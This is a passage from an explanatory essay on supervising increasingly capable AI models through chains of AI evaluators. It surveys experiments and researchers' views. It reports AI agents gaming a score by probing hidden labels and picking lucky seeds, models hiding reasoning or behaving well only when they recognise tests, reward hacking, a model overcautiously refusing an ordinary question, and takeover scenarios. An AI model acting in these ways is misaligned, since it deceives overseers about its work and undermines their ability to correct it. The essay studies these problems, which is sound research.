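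One of their tests shows why good behaviour after alignment training is hard to interpret. It checks whether the model will falsify records under pressure. Between the end of capabilities training and release, bad behaviour on this test fell from 95.2% to 0.7%, and written reasoning about oversight and grading fell from 54.9% to 2.7%. The researchers could not yet tell whether the model had learned to behave well for the right reasons or had learned to leave the wrong reasons out of its written reasoning.

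*Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* has a similar ambiguity. Training against only one kind of covert action reduced o3's rate of covert actions from 13.0% to 0.4% across 26 tests, and the improvement carried over to tests the model had not trained on. But the model also mentioned being tested about twice as often as before, and the researchers think this probably explains part of the improvement.

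AISI has tested whether models sabotage safety research, which is work close to the evaluator's job. It found that neither Claude Mythos Preview nor Opus 4.7 attempted sabotage spontaneously, but it could not rule out that the models behaved differently because they recognised the test.

### Safeguards on promotion

Developers can bring in independent evaluators. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) recommends outside audits of how well monitoring works, because most current evidence comes from developers' own tests. Auditors could work inside the company or for a separate verification organisation. Apollo Research (2026), which tests models for deception, argues that outsiders also need access to a model's internals, since a model that can deceive and recognises when it is being tested could look harmless from its outputs alone.

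The evaluator models in the loop should also be independent. An evaluator from a different starting model could not inherit traits in the way Cloud and colleagues found, and would probably share fewer correlated errors with the student. It should have no part in training the student it checks. But independence does not solve the problem of recognisable tests, because a student that recognises a test can behave well for an independent evaluator as easily as for its own supervisor.

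More realistic tests address that problem. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* takes real conversations with an earlier model, removes identifying details, and has the new model respond in the earlier one's place. Developers could test a candidate evaluator in a similar way by giving it real grading jobs from previous rounds, mixed with a few whose right answers they know, without telling it that this is a test. Unlike a specially written scenario, a real job contains few clues that it is a test. But old jobs involve weaker students, so the test is less informative about how the candidate will grade its own successors.

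Researchers can use interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, to test a student that knows it is being tested. They look for internal activity that represents "this is a test", suppress it, and see whether behaviour changes. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, reports that suppressing some of these signals in Claude Sonnet 4.5 made the model mention tests less and misbehave more. *Igor Ivanov's Shortform* quotes a similar result for Claude Opus 4.6, in which suppressing one such signal moderately increased misbehaviour and suppressing the others had much smaller effects.

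That is useful evidence for a promotion decision. If a student misbehaves more when it stops representing the situation as a test, its good behaviour partly depended on that belief. If it doesn't misbehave more, the result is harder to use, because the researchers may have missed the relevant signal. *The safe to dangerous shift is a fundamental problem* also objects that researchers need data from real use to confirm that an internal signal tracks whether the model believes it is being tested, but real use is the situation they are trying to predict. Developers should also avoid training the student against these signals, because that could just teach it to avoid detection, as Schoen and Nitishinskaya point out.

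The remaining option is to have an older trusted model keep checking students after it has been replaced. The older model is a worse judge, but its verdict does not depend on whether later promotions were sound. The nested oversight model gives a rough idea of how much this helps. In the favourable case, the two-step chain stopped a bad final student with probability 0.58. Suppose the first overseer also checks the final student directly, with a 0.50 chance of catching a bad one, and either overseer can block the promotion. If they miss bad students independently, the combined chance of stopping one is 0.79. If the older overseer catches nothing that an honest newer one would miss, it still helps when the newer one is dishonest, and the combined chance is 0.70.

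When the first overseer starts 400 points behind, the same arrangement raises the chance from 0.06 to at most about 0.14. The benefit also fades in the favourable case. If the next student is 400 points better at evading oversight, the older model's chance of catching it falls from 0.50 to 0.09, and another such step lowers it to 0.01. The older model will also reject more good work because it does not understand the work, and developers will be tempted to ignore its objections. It should remain useful longest for checks that do not get harder as students improve, such as checking access logs for files a student opened without permission.

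## Do results from today's models carry over to students no human can check?

Researchers scored almost every experiment described so far against known answers. If nobody could check a student's work, researchers could still train it on weak labels but could not calculate PGR, because both the student's score and the strong ceiling depend on ground truth.

Developers who can't check a student's answers would also lose their way of choosing a method. Burns and colleagues compared their methods against ground truth many times while developing them, although they kept their largest model and about half of the language tasks out of this process. No method was best everywhere, and the confidence loss and intermediate models each helped only in some settings. Someone with a new task and no ground truth would not know which of those settings it resembled.

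### How future students may differ

Burns and colleagues named two differences between their experiments and the superhuman case. One is that future students may be very good at predicting human judgments, including mistaken ones. Suppose people label programs as safe or unsafe, and some that they label safe contain a flaw no reviewer noticed. A student that can detect the flaw could learn to predict either whether a program is safe or whether a reviewer would call it safe. Predicting the reviewer's judgment would fit the labels better. A student that learns to do this is called a human simulator, and it would repeat people's mistakes no matter how capable it was.

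Writing the supervisor's verdict into every prompt stopped nearly all improvement, but it was an artificial test for this. Burns and colleagues suggest a more natural test in which third-grade children supervise the strongest current models. These models have read a great deal of human writing, so they might imitate a child's mistakes more easily than a small model's.

The other difference is that superhuman knowledge may never have appeared in the training text. GPT-4's training text almost certainly included simple science questions like those in SciQ, along with their answers, so weak labels only had to draw out something people had already demonstrated there. A skill that a model discovered by itself might be harder to draw out.

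Burns and colleagues tested this with the image classifier AlexNet as the supervisor. The two students were trained with DINO, a method that learns from pictures without labels. The researchers froze each student, trained a simple classifier on top of it using AlexNet's labels for 40,000 pictures, and tested the classifier on another 10,000.

| Student | AlexNet's accuracy | Student trained on AlexNet's labels | Strong ceiling | PGR |
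|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINO ResNet-50 | 56.6% | 60.7% | 63.7% | 58% |
| DINO ViT-B/8 | 56.6% | 64.2% | 74.9% | 42% |

Both students beat their supervisor, but the better one fell 10.7 points short of its ceiling, while the other fell 3.0 points short. People had also named the categories and could recognise them at a glance, so this tested unlabelled knowledge but not superhuman knowledge.

A later experiment came closer. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (Wen, Ankner and colleagues, 2025) gave a model pairs of blog posts, one by a man and one by a woman, and asked which was the man's. People were right about 60% of the time. Starting with no labels, the researchers searched for a set of labels that the model could easily predict from one another and that did not contradict each other, then trained the model on them. It reached about 80%, as high as with the true labels. Giving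 it examples labelled by people worked much less well, which is unsurprising because those labels were only 53.8% accurate.

So a model can outperform people on a task and show it without their help. But this model had probably read many blogs whose authors mentioned their sex, so its knowledge may not have been the hidden kind that worried Burns and colleagues. The procedure also relies on the right answer being the most prominent pattern in the data.

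Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, tested what happens when it isn't. They applied a range of similar methods to public statements that differed in both accuracy and political leaning. When the prompt asked whether a statement was factually correct, nearly all the methods produced labels that matched its political leaning better than its accuracy. On mathematics problems, most methods lost more than 10 percentage points of accuracy when the prompt mentioned a character who agreed with one of the solutions. The researchers noticed because they had the answers. Without them, a method could sort statements by the wrong property and nobody would know until something went badly wrong. (They used models with at most 70 billion parameters and did not test weak-to-strong training itself.)

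### When AI agents search for better methods

A 2026 study by Wen, Qiu and colleagues reports the most impressive recent progress in weak-to-strong training, and is also the clearest example of progress that depends on known answers. The supervisor was a Qwen model with 0.5 billion parameters, and the student was one with 4 billion. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four earlier methods by hand and reached a PGR of 0.23 on chat preferences. Nine Claude Opus 4.6 agents working in parallel then raised it to 0.97 in five days, which took 800 hours of combined work and cost about $18,000.

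The agents proposed ideas, ran experiments and shared their findings. They never saw the true labels, but they could submit predictions for scoring as often as they liked. One of their best methods, with a PGR of 0.93, finds a pattern in the student's internal activity that separates contradictory answers, and gives more weight to weak labels that agree with that pattern. It then adjusts the student so that the order of two answers does not affect its verdict. Developers could run this method without knowing any correct answers. But many other methods sounded just as reasonable, and the agents needed the scores to tell which ones worked.

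The agents also found ways to raise the score without solving the problem:

- On mathematics, they noticed that the most common answer to a problem was usually the right one.
- On programming, they wrote tests and ran the code, bypassing both supervisor and student. They also worked out which solutions came from the same model, and which models were usually right.
- They trained with many random seeds, kept the luckiest result and built on it.
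- They changed one prediction at a time and watched whether PGR rose, which revealed the true label.

None of the researchers had predicted these tricks, and after the researchers patched the environment, the agents found new ones. Limiting submissions helped only when the limit was about ten submissions over hundreds of hours.

Because the agents could check their progress so often, 0.97 probably overstates how good the method is. Its performance on other tasks is better evidence. The researchers moved two of the agents' methods from chat preferences to mathematics and programming, allowing changes only to settings. The best method worked on both, but the other worked only on mathematics because it relied on the student's untrained guesses, which were much worse for code.

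The method that made no clear difference on Claude Sonnet 4 had reached a PGR of 0.78 on the small models. It estimates how likely each weak label is to be wrong, partly from how strongly the student prefers one answer before training, and uses those estimates to correct the labels. On Anthropic's production data, Sonnet's preferences before training were too slight for the method to correct much. The researchers suspect they asked for those preferences in the wrong way, since they only tried making the model choose between A and B without reasoning first.

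If an automated evaluator had supplied the score, the agents would have searched just as hard for methods that exploited its mistakes, and there would have been no held-out answers to expose them. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) call this kind of work "hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks", which lack clear criteria and on which human judgement is systematically flawed. They argue that when people select research they approve of, the remaining errors are mostly ones that reviewers miss. This would happen even if the agents weren't trying to deceive anyone.

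### Fixing failures that people can measure

Agents can also work directly on alignment if people have already built good tests. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had Claude Opus 4.8 agents reduce ten failures, such as deception, sycophancy and giving in to jailbreaks, in models with roughly 2 to 7 billion parameters. For each failure, the agents tried to improve results on three to five tests at once. The overall score was a geometric mean, so a method that left any one result unimproved scored zero. The researchers rejected methods that significantly reduced a model's general ability.

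For all ten failures, the top method also improved results on a test that the agents had never seen. The methods still worked on models up to 4.7 times as large. But the gains did not carry over when agents worked on only one test instead of several, so it matters that people had measured each failure in several ways.

Twenty-eight experienced safety researchers contributed ideas for seven of the failures, with up to eight hours for each idea. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. However, the humans could not test and revise their ideas. The agents' result was also the best of about 150 scored methods. If 150 methods were equally good and each score had a random error of about 3 points, the top score would be about 8 points too high. Fresh tests can correct this error, but they can't correct a flaw in what the tests measure.

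The agents cheated less than in the weak-to-strong study, or at least the monitors caught less. The researchers found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In most of these, the agent reran an unchanged method, hoping for a better score.

In one experiment that resembles a step of the loop, Claude Sonnet 5 wrote training data for an early version of the slightly more capable Claude Opus 4.8. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, the resulting model reached 65% on the study's alignment measure, compared with 72% for the released Opus 4.8. The winning attempt used only about 2,400 examples. A weaker model can therefore do useful alignment work on a stronger one. But the gap in ability was small, the early version had already had some alignment training, and the score covered only the ten failures that people had chosen. Chen and colleagues point out that agents can't work on a failure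 that is too new or too rare for anyone to have built a test for it. They also expect progress to slow as failures start to appear only during tasks that take days, because each attempt would then take far longer to score.

### Stand-ins for work that no one can check

Some experiments recreate part of the superhuman problem with answers that people can check. In the simplest, a student is trained on easy problems, where labels are reliable, and tested on hard ones. Burns and colleagues tried this with chess puzzles, using difficulty ratings based on human attempts. Models trained on correct solutions to easy puzzles improved on average, often even on puzzles much harder than those they had trained on. On the hardest puzzles, rated 2000 or more, they did no better than before training, and sometimes slightly worse.

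With every label correct, harder training examples generally gave better results on language tasks, but large models often did well after training only on easy ones. Easy examples worked very well when GPT-4 ranked the questions by difficulty, although ranking errors may have put some hard questions in the easy group.

Later studies also disagree. *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels* (2025) cites earlier work in which models trained on easy problems often did about as well on hard ones as models trained on hard problems. Its own experiments measured difficulty by how well models did on each problem, and found only limited transfer.

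Canavan and colleagues had one encouraging result. They trained a simple classifier on a model's internal activity, using statements about which of two numbers is larger, and then used it to detect malicious computer commands. It ranked a safe sequence of commands above a malicious one 87% of the time with a 70-billion-parameter model, but only 67% of the time with an 8-billion-parameter model. The classifier also confused accuracy with political leaning on the public statements.

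Because people can still solve the "hard" problems in these experiments, the results can show how far training on reliable labels generalizes, but not how far it would need to. Bowkis and colleagues illustrate the underlying difficulty with developers who train a model to predict the results of existing honesty tests, hoping that it will learn to design an experiment that reveals whether another model is honest. To find out whether the training carried over, the developers would have to be able to judge that experiment.

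Another stand-in uses people with different levels of expertise. *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (2026) describes sandwiching experiments, in which a non-expert who could not do or judge a task alone supervises a model, and researchers compare the result with what expert supervision would achieve. The labels then contain real human mistakes, so this setup tests the human-simulator problem better than a small model does.

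The results have become less encouraging as models have improved. In 2022, Bowman and colleagues found that people who consulted a model did better than either the people or the model alone. *Confirmation bias* (2025) reports two later studies in which the model was already highly accurate, and the methods tested for helping people judge its answers gave no overall advantage. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) may explain why, as it found that the AI was wrong and the people were right on only 8.9% of items. Always choosing correctly between them would have gained 8.9 percentage points, but simply combining the two sets of judgments gained 0.4.

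Sandwiching can therefore show whether a method helps people supervise work they don't understand, but it cannot reveal mistakes that would also fool the experts.

Games avoid that limit because anyone can see who won, even when a model plays far better than any person. Kim and colleagues cite AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go, as an AI that surpasses people in a single domain. Researchers could have amateurs label which of two moves is better, train a superhuman player on those labels to judge moves, and then use games between strong players to check which of its judgments were right. This would test whether human labels can draw out knowledge that no human has. In mathematics, a proof checker can check the model's answers. But there is no exact definition of a good safety argument, as there is of a win or a valid proof.

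For less clear-cut judgments, Bowkis and colleagues suggest using research problems that people solved after a model's training data ended. The model would have to weigh incomplete evidence as the original researchers did, and its judgment could be compared with what they eventually found. Such problems are probably the closest stand-in for judging alignment research, although they leave out questions that nobody has settled.

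### Who checks what people want?

An evaluator can improve at mathematics by comparing its verdicts with a proof checker's, but there is no equivalent check for questions about what people want, because the right answers depend on the people themselves. The argument that the loop's target could move without anyone noticing is based on this difference.

Suppose each new evaluator disagrees with its predecessor on 2% of questions about what users want, always in favour of more cautious answers. Each replacement would look safe on its own, but after ten rounds the evaluator could disagree with the people who trained the first one on as many as 20% of questions.

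Anchor labels would reveal this on questions people can still answer, but they work less well on decisions people understand only through a model's explanation. Suppose a model designs a new water system for a city. Engineers could measure whether the taps run, but residents would have to decide whether they accept the loss of a wetland. If the plan is too complicated for them to study, their answer will depend on how a model summarises it. An evaluator whose standards have shifted slightly could write a summary that seems fair by those standards, and the residents' approval would then appear to confirm the shifted standards. The residents' views may also change for good reasons, so disagreement with old labels does not prove that the evaluator has drifted.

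There is some evidence that models do not separate questions with right answers from matters of preference well. Canavan and colleagues mixed solutions to mathematics problems with political statements about how things ought to be. Ideally, a method would be confident about the mathematics and score the political statements near the middle. The methods they tested were about as confident on the political statements as on the mathematics. An evaluator like that would grade a matter of preference as if it had a right answer, when it should ask a person instead.

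Wen, Ankner and colleagues also built a task to show what a model cannot learn without people. They imagined a reader who loves the sun and counted a poem as better if it mentioned the word "sun". Their procedure for finding consistent labels did no better than guessing. Greater intelligence would not have helped, because the poems contained no information about what this reader liked.

The reply is that people have written a great deal about most of what they want, and a more capable model should understand it better than a weak one does. When Wen, Ankner and colleagues applied the same procedure to a more ordinary question, which of two answers is more helpful and harmless, the trained model agreed with the majority of four human raters 68.0% of the time, compared with 65.5% for a model trained on labels from individual people. Each person's labels contain mistakes and quirks, and the first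 model seems to have recovered something closer to the shared view.

They then trained a reward model for Claude 4 Sonnet without human preference labels and used it to train an assistant. On average, the assistant scored as well as one trained with Anthropic's human labels. It did better on chat and safety, and worse on mathematics and code. This is a strong result for the optimists, since one might expect human labels to matter most for chat and safety. But the scores came from a production reward model for Claude 4 Opus, so the experiment shows agreement with Anthropic's existing standard and could not have revealed a flaw in it.

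A model can also identify what people want without acting on it. Kim and colleagues note that models can readily recognise harmful content and still fail to behave safely. An evaluator could likewise predict what users would prefer and still give high grades to whatever its predecessor rewarded. Wen, Ankner and colleagues themselves expect people to keep writing the principles a model should follow, and to check that it interprets them as intended.

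Burns and colleagues try to narrow the problem by assuming that developers can align a superhuman research model well enough to avoid catastrophe without first settling hard questions about human values. The evaluator in their plan would mainly need to judge whether a statement is honest, whether code contains a back door and whether a model followed its instructions. Most of these are questions of fact, which evaluators should answer more accurately as they improve. The assumption is plausible for the first few rounds, while people are still setting the goals, but it becomes harder to defend once the evaluator has to choose between plans whose consequences nobody has thought about.

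## Why do some researchers expect step-by-step supervision to work and others expect it to fail?

Researchers mostly disagree about whether good behaviour in models that people can check will carry over to models that people can't. Hardly anyone thinks step-by-step supervision is sure to work, and several who expect problems would still try it.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), is the best-known pessimist. Geoffrey Irving, who helped propose debate as a way of supervising models, is now chief scientist of Resolution, a new organisation working on superalignment (aligning superintelligent AI). The two debated at the ILIAD III conference in August 2026 (gustaf, 2026, *Transcript*). Yudkowsky said he expected superalignment to be "kind of beyond the reach of current human institutions", and Irving signalled strong disagreement.

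Irving thinks the problem is within reach but unsolved, and he doesn't champion what AI companies are doing. In a 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, a career advice organisation, he said that having models supervise themselves as they get stronger could work, but that nobody has a strong argument that it will.

### The case for small steps

OpenAI's 2023 superalignment plan, led by Jan Leike and Ilya Sutskever, is appealing because people only have to do the first step, aligning an automated researcher whose work they can mostly still follow. That researcher then takes over the later steps.

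Leike set out much of the reasoning in *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach* (2022), where he argued that judging work is easier than doing it in most areas of life, including science, so people could use a model's ideas about alignment even if they couldn't have come up with them. The 2023 experiments of Burns and colleagues added a second reason for hope, since a supervisor that only has to steer a student towards knowledge the student already has can make many mistakes and still succeed.

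Irving offers a thought experiment that makes the plan seem more reasonable. He imagines a perfectly aligned superintelligence going back in time to supervise its own training from the start. He thinks this would go fine, possibly with the algorithms companies use today. In reality, each model gets its guidance from a slightly weaker one or from an earlier version of itself. If he is right, the training method may already be good enough, and the open question is whether a chain of imperfect supervisors can replace the perfect one.

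### When judging stops being easier

Irving's main worry about debate came from an experiment with people. Beth Barnes, a researcher he hired at OpenAI, had pairs of people argue about the answers to physics problems in front of a judge who did not know the answers. She found several ways for a dishonest debater to win and changed the rules to stop all but one. In that one, the dishonest debater gave a long, complicated argument that sounded right but was wrong, and neither debater could find the mistake. The honest debater could only say that there must be a flaw somewhere, and the dishonest one could reply that anyone who knew of a flaw could point to it.

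Researchers call this an obfuscated argument. If such an argument has 100 steps and only one is flawed, a judge who checks a single step at random has a 1% chance of finding the flaw. The judge could reject every argument that the honest debater can't fully check, but that would also rule out correct arguments that are long and difficult.

Irving expects the same problem to threaten any method in which a model explains its work to a weaker judge, including iterated amplification. In 2025 he and two colleagues proposed prover-estimator debate, in which one debater breaks a claim into parts and the other estimates how likely each part is to be true. They proved that an honest debater can win, but only when the argument's conclusion does not depend on tiny changes in those estimates. Irving still says the problem has no good solution.

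Today's models are of limited help in finding out how common subtle flaws in long arguments would be. According to Irving, their accuracy decays after a couple of turns of debate, whereas people can argue for hours and trade dozens or hundreds of points. A debate that becomes unreliable by the third turn ends too early to reach such a flaw.

He gives a second example from the board game Go. A program trained for long enough against an opponent of fixed strength learns tricks that beat that opponent but loses badly to a better one. Irving, who used to be a strong amateur, noticed the same thing in himself when he played too many weak opponents.

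This is a good argument against a fixed supervisor, but Go also provides one of the best arguments for an improving one. DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero learned by playing against itself, so its opponent improved as it did. A new version replaced the current best as the source of training games only if it won more than 55% of 400 games against it. The program became far better than any human player.

The rules of Go decided who had won each of those games, so every promotion was based on ground truth. Even so, self-play can leave serious blind spots. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained an attacker that won more than 97% of its games against KataGo, a superhuman program that had also learned through self-play. The attacker had found a type of position that KataGo misjudged, though it did not play Go well in general. Training against earlier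 versions of itself had evidently not exposed this weakness in KataGo. An automated evaluator could have similar blind spots, without fixed rules that would reveal its mistakes.

### Does good behaviour correct itself?

Irving traces his disagreement with AI companies to conversations at OpenAI in 2018 or 2019. By his account, Dario Amodei, now the head of Anthropic, thought that good behaviour would generalise if you trained a model on plenty of it and then scaled the model up. Irving trusted generalisation less, partly because of what he had seen in training. He later worked at DeepMind on Sparrow, a model trained mostly to answer factual questions without saying anything racist. When the team added some poetry to its training, Sparrow still answered questions politely but readily wrote racist poems.

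Irving's interviewer, Tom Reed, objected that Sparrow was a weak model and that a much more capable one would surely apply the rule to poetry too. Irving replied that Claude Fable had recently treated an ordinary question about his rental contract as something like a cyberattack. He accepts that generalisation may improve with capability but thinks companies rely on it too much. Both anecdotes are limited evidence, because an overcautious refusal is a different kind of mistake from a racist poem, and neither shows what a model would do with more power.

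The more hopeful argument is that the loop might correct its own mistakes. Paul Christiano, who first proposed bootstrapping, argued in 2017 that a model trying to help people stay in control would also help them fix its remaining faults. It would therefore move towards good behaviour from a wide range of starting points, which he called a broad basin of attraction. Irving uses the same image but adds that there may also be a basin that draws models towards bad behaviour.

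Suppose, for illustration, that each evaluator passes on 80% of its predecessor's faults and adds one unit of its own. The total then settles at five units. If each passes on 110% instead, the total grows without limit, however good the first evaluator was. In Irving's hopeful case, small faults shrink and large ones grow, so the first trusted evaluator could be imperfect but would have to be good enough, and nobody knows how good that is. He sees no prospect of specifying a superintelligence's goals exactly in time, so he expects people to fail if success requires that much precision.

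Yudkowsky criticized Christiano's version, iterated amplification, in *Challenges to Christiano's capability amplification proposal* (2018). In iterated amplification, a team of model copies answers questions that no single copy could. Yudkowsky argued that if the team understands something its members don't, the members' good intentions may have no influence on what the team does with it. He compared the team to the philosopher John Searle's Chinese room, in which a man who knows no Chinese follows written rules for replying in Chinese. The room could order a meal in perfect Chinese, but the man couldn't make it order what he likes.

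The objection also applies to a chain of evaluators. Even if each one follows its training faithfully, the verdicts could stop reflecting what the people at the start of the chain wanted, because more judging does not by itself add information about their wishes.

Christiano, whose comments appear in the same post, agreed that Yudkowsky had described real difficulties. But he thought most of them would also affect other approaches to alignment, so they were no reason to prefer an alternative. His idea of corrigibility, a disposition to accept correction and keep people in control, is also an answer to the Chinese room. A corrigible evaluator doesn't need to know everything people want, as long as it notices when it doesn't know and asks them, so much less has to be passed down the chain than the whole of human values.

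Yudkowsky doubted that training on human-labelled examples would make a model disposed to accept correction. He thought deferring to others conflicts with pursuing goals, because almost any goal is easier to reach if nobody can interfere. Today's models do accept correction most of the time, which supports Christiano's view. But Yudkowsky's argument is mainly about models capable enough to gain something by resisting, so it would be compatible with good behaviour in less capable ones.

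### What today's models tell us

Evan Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic, agrees with the optimists about current language models but still worries about the future. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025), he considers most current models "pretty well aligned". He would find it hard to choose between Claude 3 Opus and a median human if he had to trust one of them to work out its values in full and act on them.

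He worries that people have so far faced only the easy version of the problem. When a model makes a mistake today, someone can usually find it in the record, change the training and try again. The misaligned models that researchers have found often wrote out their bad reasoning in plain words. Once the work is too complex to follow, people lose the ground truth they need to make these corrections.

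He also argues that more capable models may misbehave differently. A language model can play many characters, including a fictional AI villain and a superintelligence that behaves as the model predicts a real one would. A weak model plays the superintelligence badly, so training selects against that character. A strong model can play it well, and the character might be aligned or misaligned. A misaligned one would hide its misalignment far better than the fictional villain does. A loop that promotes the most capable student would apply the same selection in every round.

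In early 2024, Hubinger put the chance of a catastrophic problem from misaligned characters at 10–15%. His largest estimate, 20–25%, was for models trained by reinforcement learning on long real-world tasks, such as running a company, where gaining resources and influence helps with almost any goal. He says this kind of training has barely begun.

He has become less worried that pretraining alone would produce a dangerously misaligned model. He used to put the chance at 5–10% and now puts it at 1–5%, because much larger models have continued to behave like predictors with no goals of their own. Optimists can fairly say that the evidence so far has not supported this prediction of trouble. They can also say that models have become extremely capable without ruthlessly pursuing a single goal, and that this is evidence about the hard part of the problem too.

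Irving is more pessimistic, based on current models. Companies have tried hard to stop reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score without doing the task properly, but their released models still do it. He finds it hard to be confident that companies can fix faults they can't see when they haven't fixed a visible one despite many chances.

### Can early models do the research?

Leike and Sutskever's plan rests on the hope that the evaluator will stay reliable until aligned models find a better method. Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who has written a series of essays on alignment, shares a version of this hope. In an earlier essay, he describes a "sweet spot" in which models are capable enough to speed up safety work greatly but not yet capable enough to overpower people.

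Carlsmith (2025), in *Giving AIs safe motivations*, describes four steps that the research would have to achieve. First, developers get a model to follow instructions in situations where it has no real chance of escaping their control. Second, they make sure that it isn't faking. Third, they study how its behaviour generalises until they can justifiably predict that it will also follow instructions when it does have such a chance. Fourth, they give it instructions that rule out going rogue. He calls the first three steps deep challenges and hopes that AI labour will speed up the science they need. He says the four steps are not a solution, and he is unsure whether they even count as a plan. He considers it a key open question whether scalable oversight can achieve the first step.

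Christiano, who runs the Alignment Research Center and recently joined OpenAI's board, thinks that fixing reward hacks and building better graders will help for the next few generations of models, according to Patel's (2026) summary in *Paul Christiano*. But he thinks no single current approach has better than even odds of letting people control a superintelligence. He too now hopes, with little confidence, that AI models will work out how to make that control possible while they are rapidly improving one another.

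Several approaches that are each unlikely to work could still give good odds that at least one does. If five approaches each have a 40% chance of working, and they succeed or fail independently, the chance that at least one works is 92%. But if the same problem would make all five fail, such as a change in how models behave once they pass human level, the chance is still only 40%. Researchers would also have to recognise which of the five had worked.

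Hubinger calls automating alignment research "a very good plan" but gives four reasons people can't leave the hard problems to it. People will probably still be doing much of the research themselves when those problems arrive. They have to align the automated researcher, which may require solving some of the hard problems first. They can't give it useful feedback on problems they have never worked on. And it might need more time than a race between companies allows.

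The August 2026 experiment by Chen and colleagues strengthens the case for automation where good tests exist. But the loop needs the most help with scalable oversight, which they name as a task without such tests.

Developers can partly avoid the apparent circularity in Hubinger's second reason by restricting and monitoring a model so closely that it would struggle to sabotage its research even if it were misaligned. He regards this as a second line of defence that would give developers more time over some range of capabilities. These controls are less useful for an evaluator than for a researcher, because other people and models can test a research idea before anyone relies on it, whereas the loop uses an evaluator's verdicts to train the next model straight away.

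### How many chances will there be?

In *AGI Ruin* (2022), Yudkowsky argued that people have to get alignment right on the "first critical try", meaning the first time a misaligned model could kill everyone. People normally improve a supervision loop by fixing its failures, but they couldn't recover from that one.

Christiano replied the same year, in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, that this conflates two claims. He agreed that the first critical try has to succeed, but not that people can learn nothing useful from earlier experiments and failures. Carlsmith calls much the same problem "generalization without room for mistakes" and also looks for the answer in experiments where mistakes are safe. Irving says that people have more than one chance, because current models provide some evidence, but that behaviour past human level may differ in ways people have to understand in advance.

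Irving doubts that short training tasks limit the danger. Reed raised an argument with him, which Reed attributed to the DeepMind researcher Rohin Shah, that models trained on tasks lasting a week or a month will not learn to take over the world because a takeover would take longer than that. Irving thinks this confuses the length of a plan with the length of its parts. A model could spend a week writing a plan for several years and then carry it out in week-long pieces, correcting mistakes as it went. Nor is he reassured that the cheating seen in today's models is small, because a slightly misaligned model has no obvious reason to start behaving well when it becomes able to do something worse.

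The optimists' argument is harder to defend if ability jumps between rounds. In *The Problem*, MIRI's introduction to the dangers of AI, Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues (2025) point out that game-playing programs spent little or no time at the level of top human players before far surpassing them. Within about a year, Go programs went from never winning a match against the weakest professionals to never losing one against the best. Yudkowsky and his coauthors on the piece expect AI with human-level generality to lead quickly to superintelligence.

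However, a model's capabilities can rise quickly through small steps. AlphaGo Zero surpassed its predecessors in days through a long series of versions, each only a little better than the last. Developers could likewise save intermediate versions of a model, but testing each one carefully might take weeks when the whole rise takes days.

Soares, also of MIRI, made a different argument in 2022 that taking smaller steps does not address. He expects a "sharp left turn" in which a model's abilities suddenly generalise to many new areas but its alignment does not, so the alignment it seemed to have breaks down. Testing small steps would help only if there were some warning before the breakdown. Irving's own concern doesn't require a jump in ability. A student could improve smoothly and still pass the point where people can no longer tell good work from bad.

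### Disputes that experiments could settle

Experiments could narrow several of these disagreements. Researchers could plant a known fault in 1%, 5% or 20% of a small evaluator's verdicts, run ten rounds and measure whether the fault shrinks or grows. Irving suggests a more ambitious experiment, in which researchers would train a small model along many branching paths, saving perhaps 1,000 versions, to map which early choices lead to good behaviour and which to bad. Such a map might show when a model is close to a branch and needs more attention.

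Researchers could also test for obfuscated arguments by giving debaters long problems with known answers and counting how often the honest side correctly rejects an argument but can't find the flaw. They would have to repeat the test with each generation of models, because current ones may be too weak to produce such arguments.

For hidden misalignment, Hubinger recommends model organisms, which are models that researchers deliberately give a fault so that they know what a good test should detect. He expects the best evidence about a future training method to come from trying it on these models first. He also hopes that interpretability can keep the cycle of correction going. A more capable model can behave better in a test, but it isn't necessarily better at not thinking about the test, and interpretability might detect those thoughts.

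None of this would show directly what happens past human level. Irving proposes combining small experiments, each designed around a particular obstacle, with mathematical models of superintelligent students. A proof that a supervision method works in a simple model of this kind would be valuable, although the real student might not fit the model. He says nobody can currently prove this for any of the methods in use.

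### Disputes about pace and risk

Forecasts differ on how much time there is for such work. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo puts the odds that AI will be more competent than any human expert before 2029 above 50%, while the AI researcher Ege Erdil puts them at around 20%. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040. At one round every six months, the loop would have about four rounds before 2029 and about 26 before 2040. The same method could look reckless on the first schedule and reasonable on the second, which would give developers far more chances to notice a slow decline and fix it.

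Irving thinks superintelligence will most likely arrive within two or three years. Christiano told Patel there is perhaps a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year if nobody slows down. He puts the risk of an AI takeover in that year closer to 10% than to 1%, and significantly higher than 10% if developers don't take precautions that slow them down much.

People who agree on all these numbers could still disagree about what to do. Someone who expects a rival to build superintelligence anyway might accept a supervision method with even odds of working, while someone who thinks a pause is possible would not. Irving wants companies to slow down now. He thinks the safer training methods may turn out to be two to ten times slower, which a company in a close race is unlikely to accept. He admits that waiting would delay the benefits of stronger models, but he thinks society has barely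 begun to use the models it already has.

Christiano wants companies to stop improving their algorithms until they can protect their models and research secrets from theft. Otherwise, he argues, a company that saw its models going wrong could not safely stop, because a stolen copy might continue to improve elsewhere. A promotion test protects people only if the developers are free to act on a bad result.
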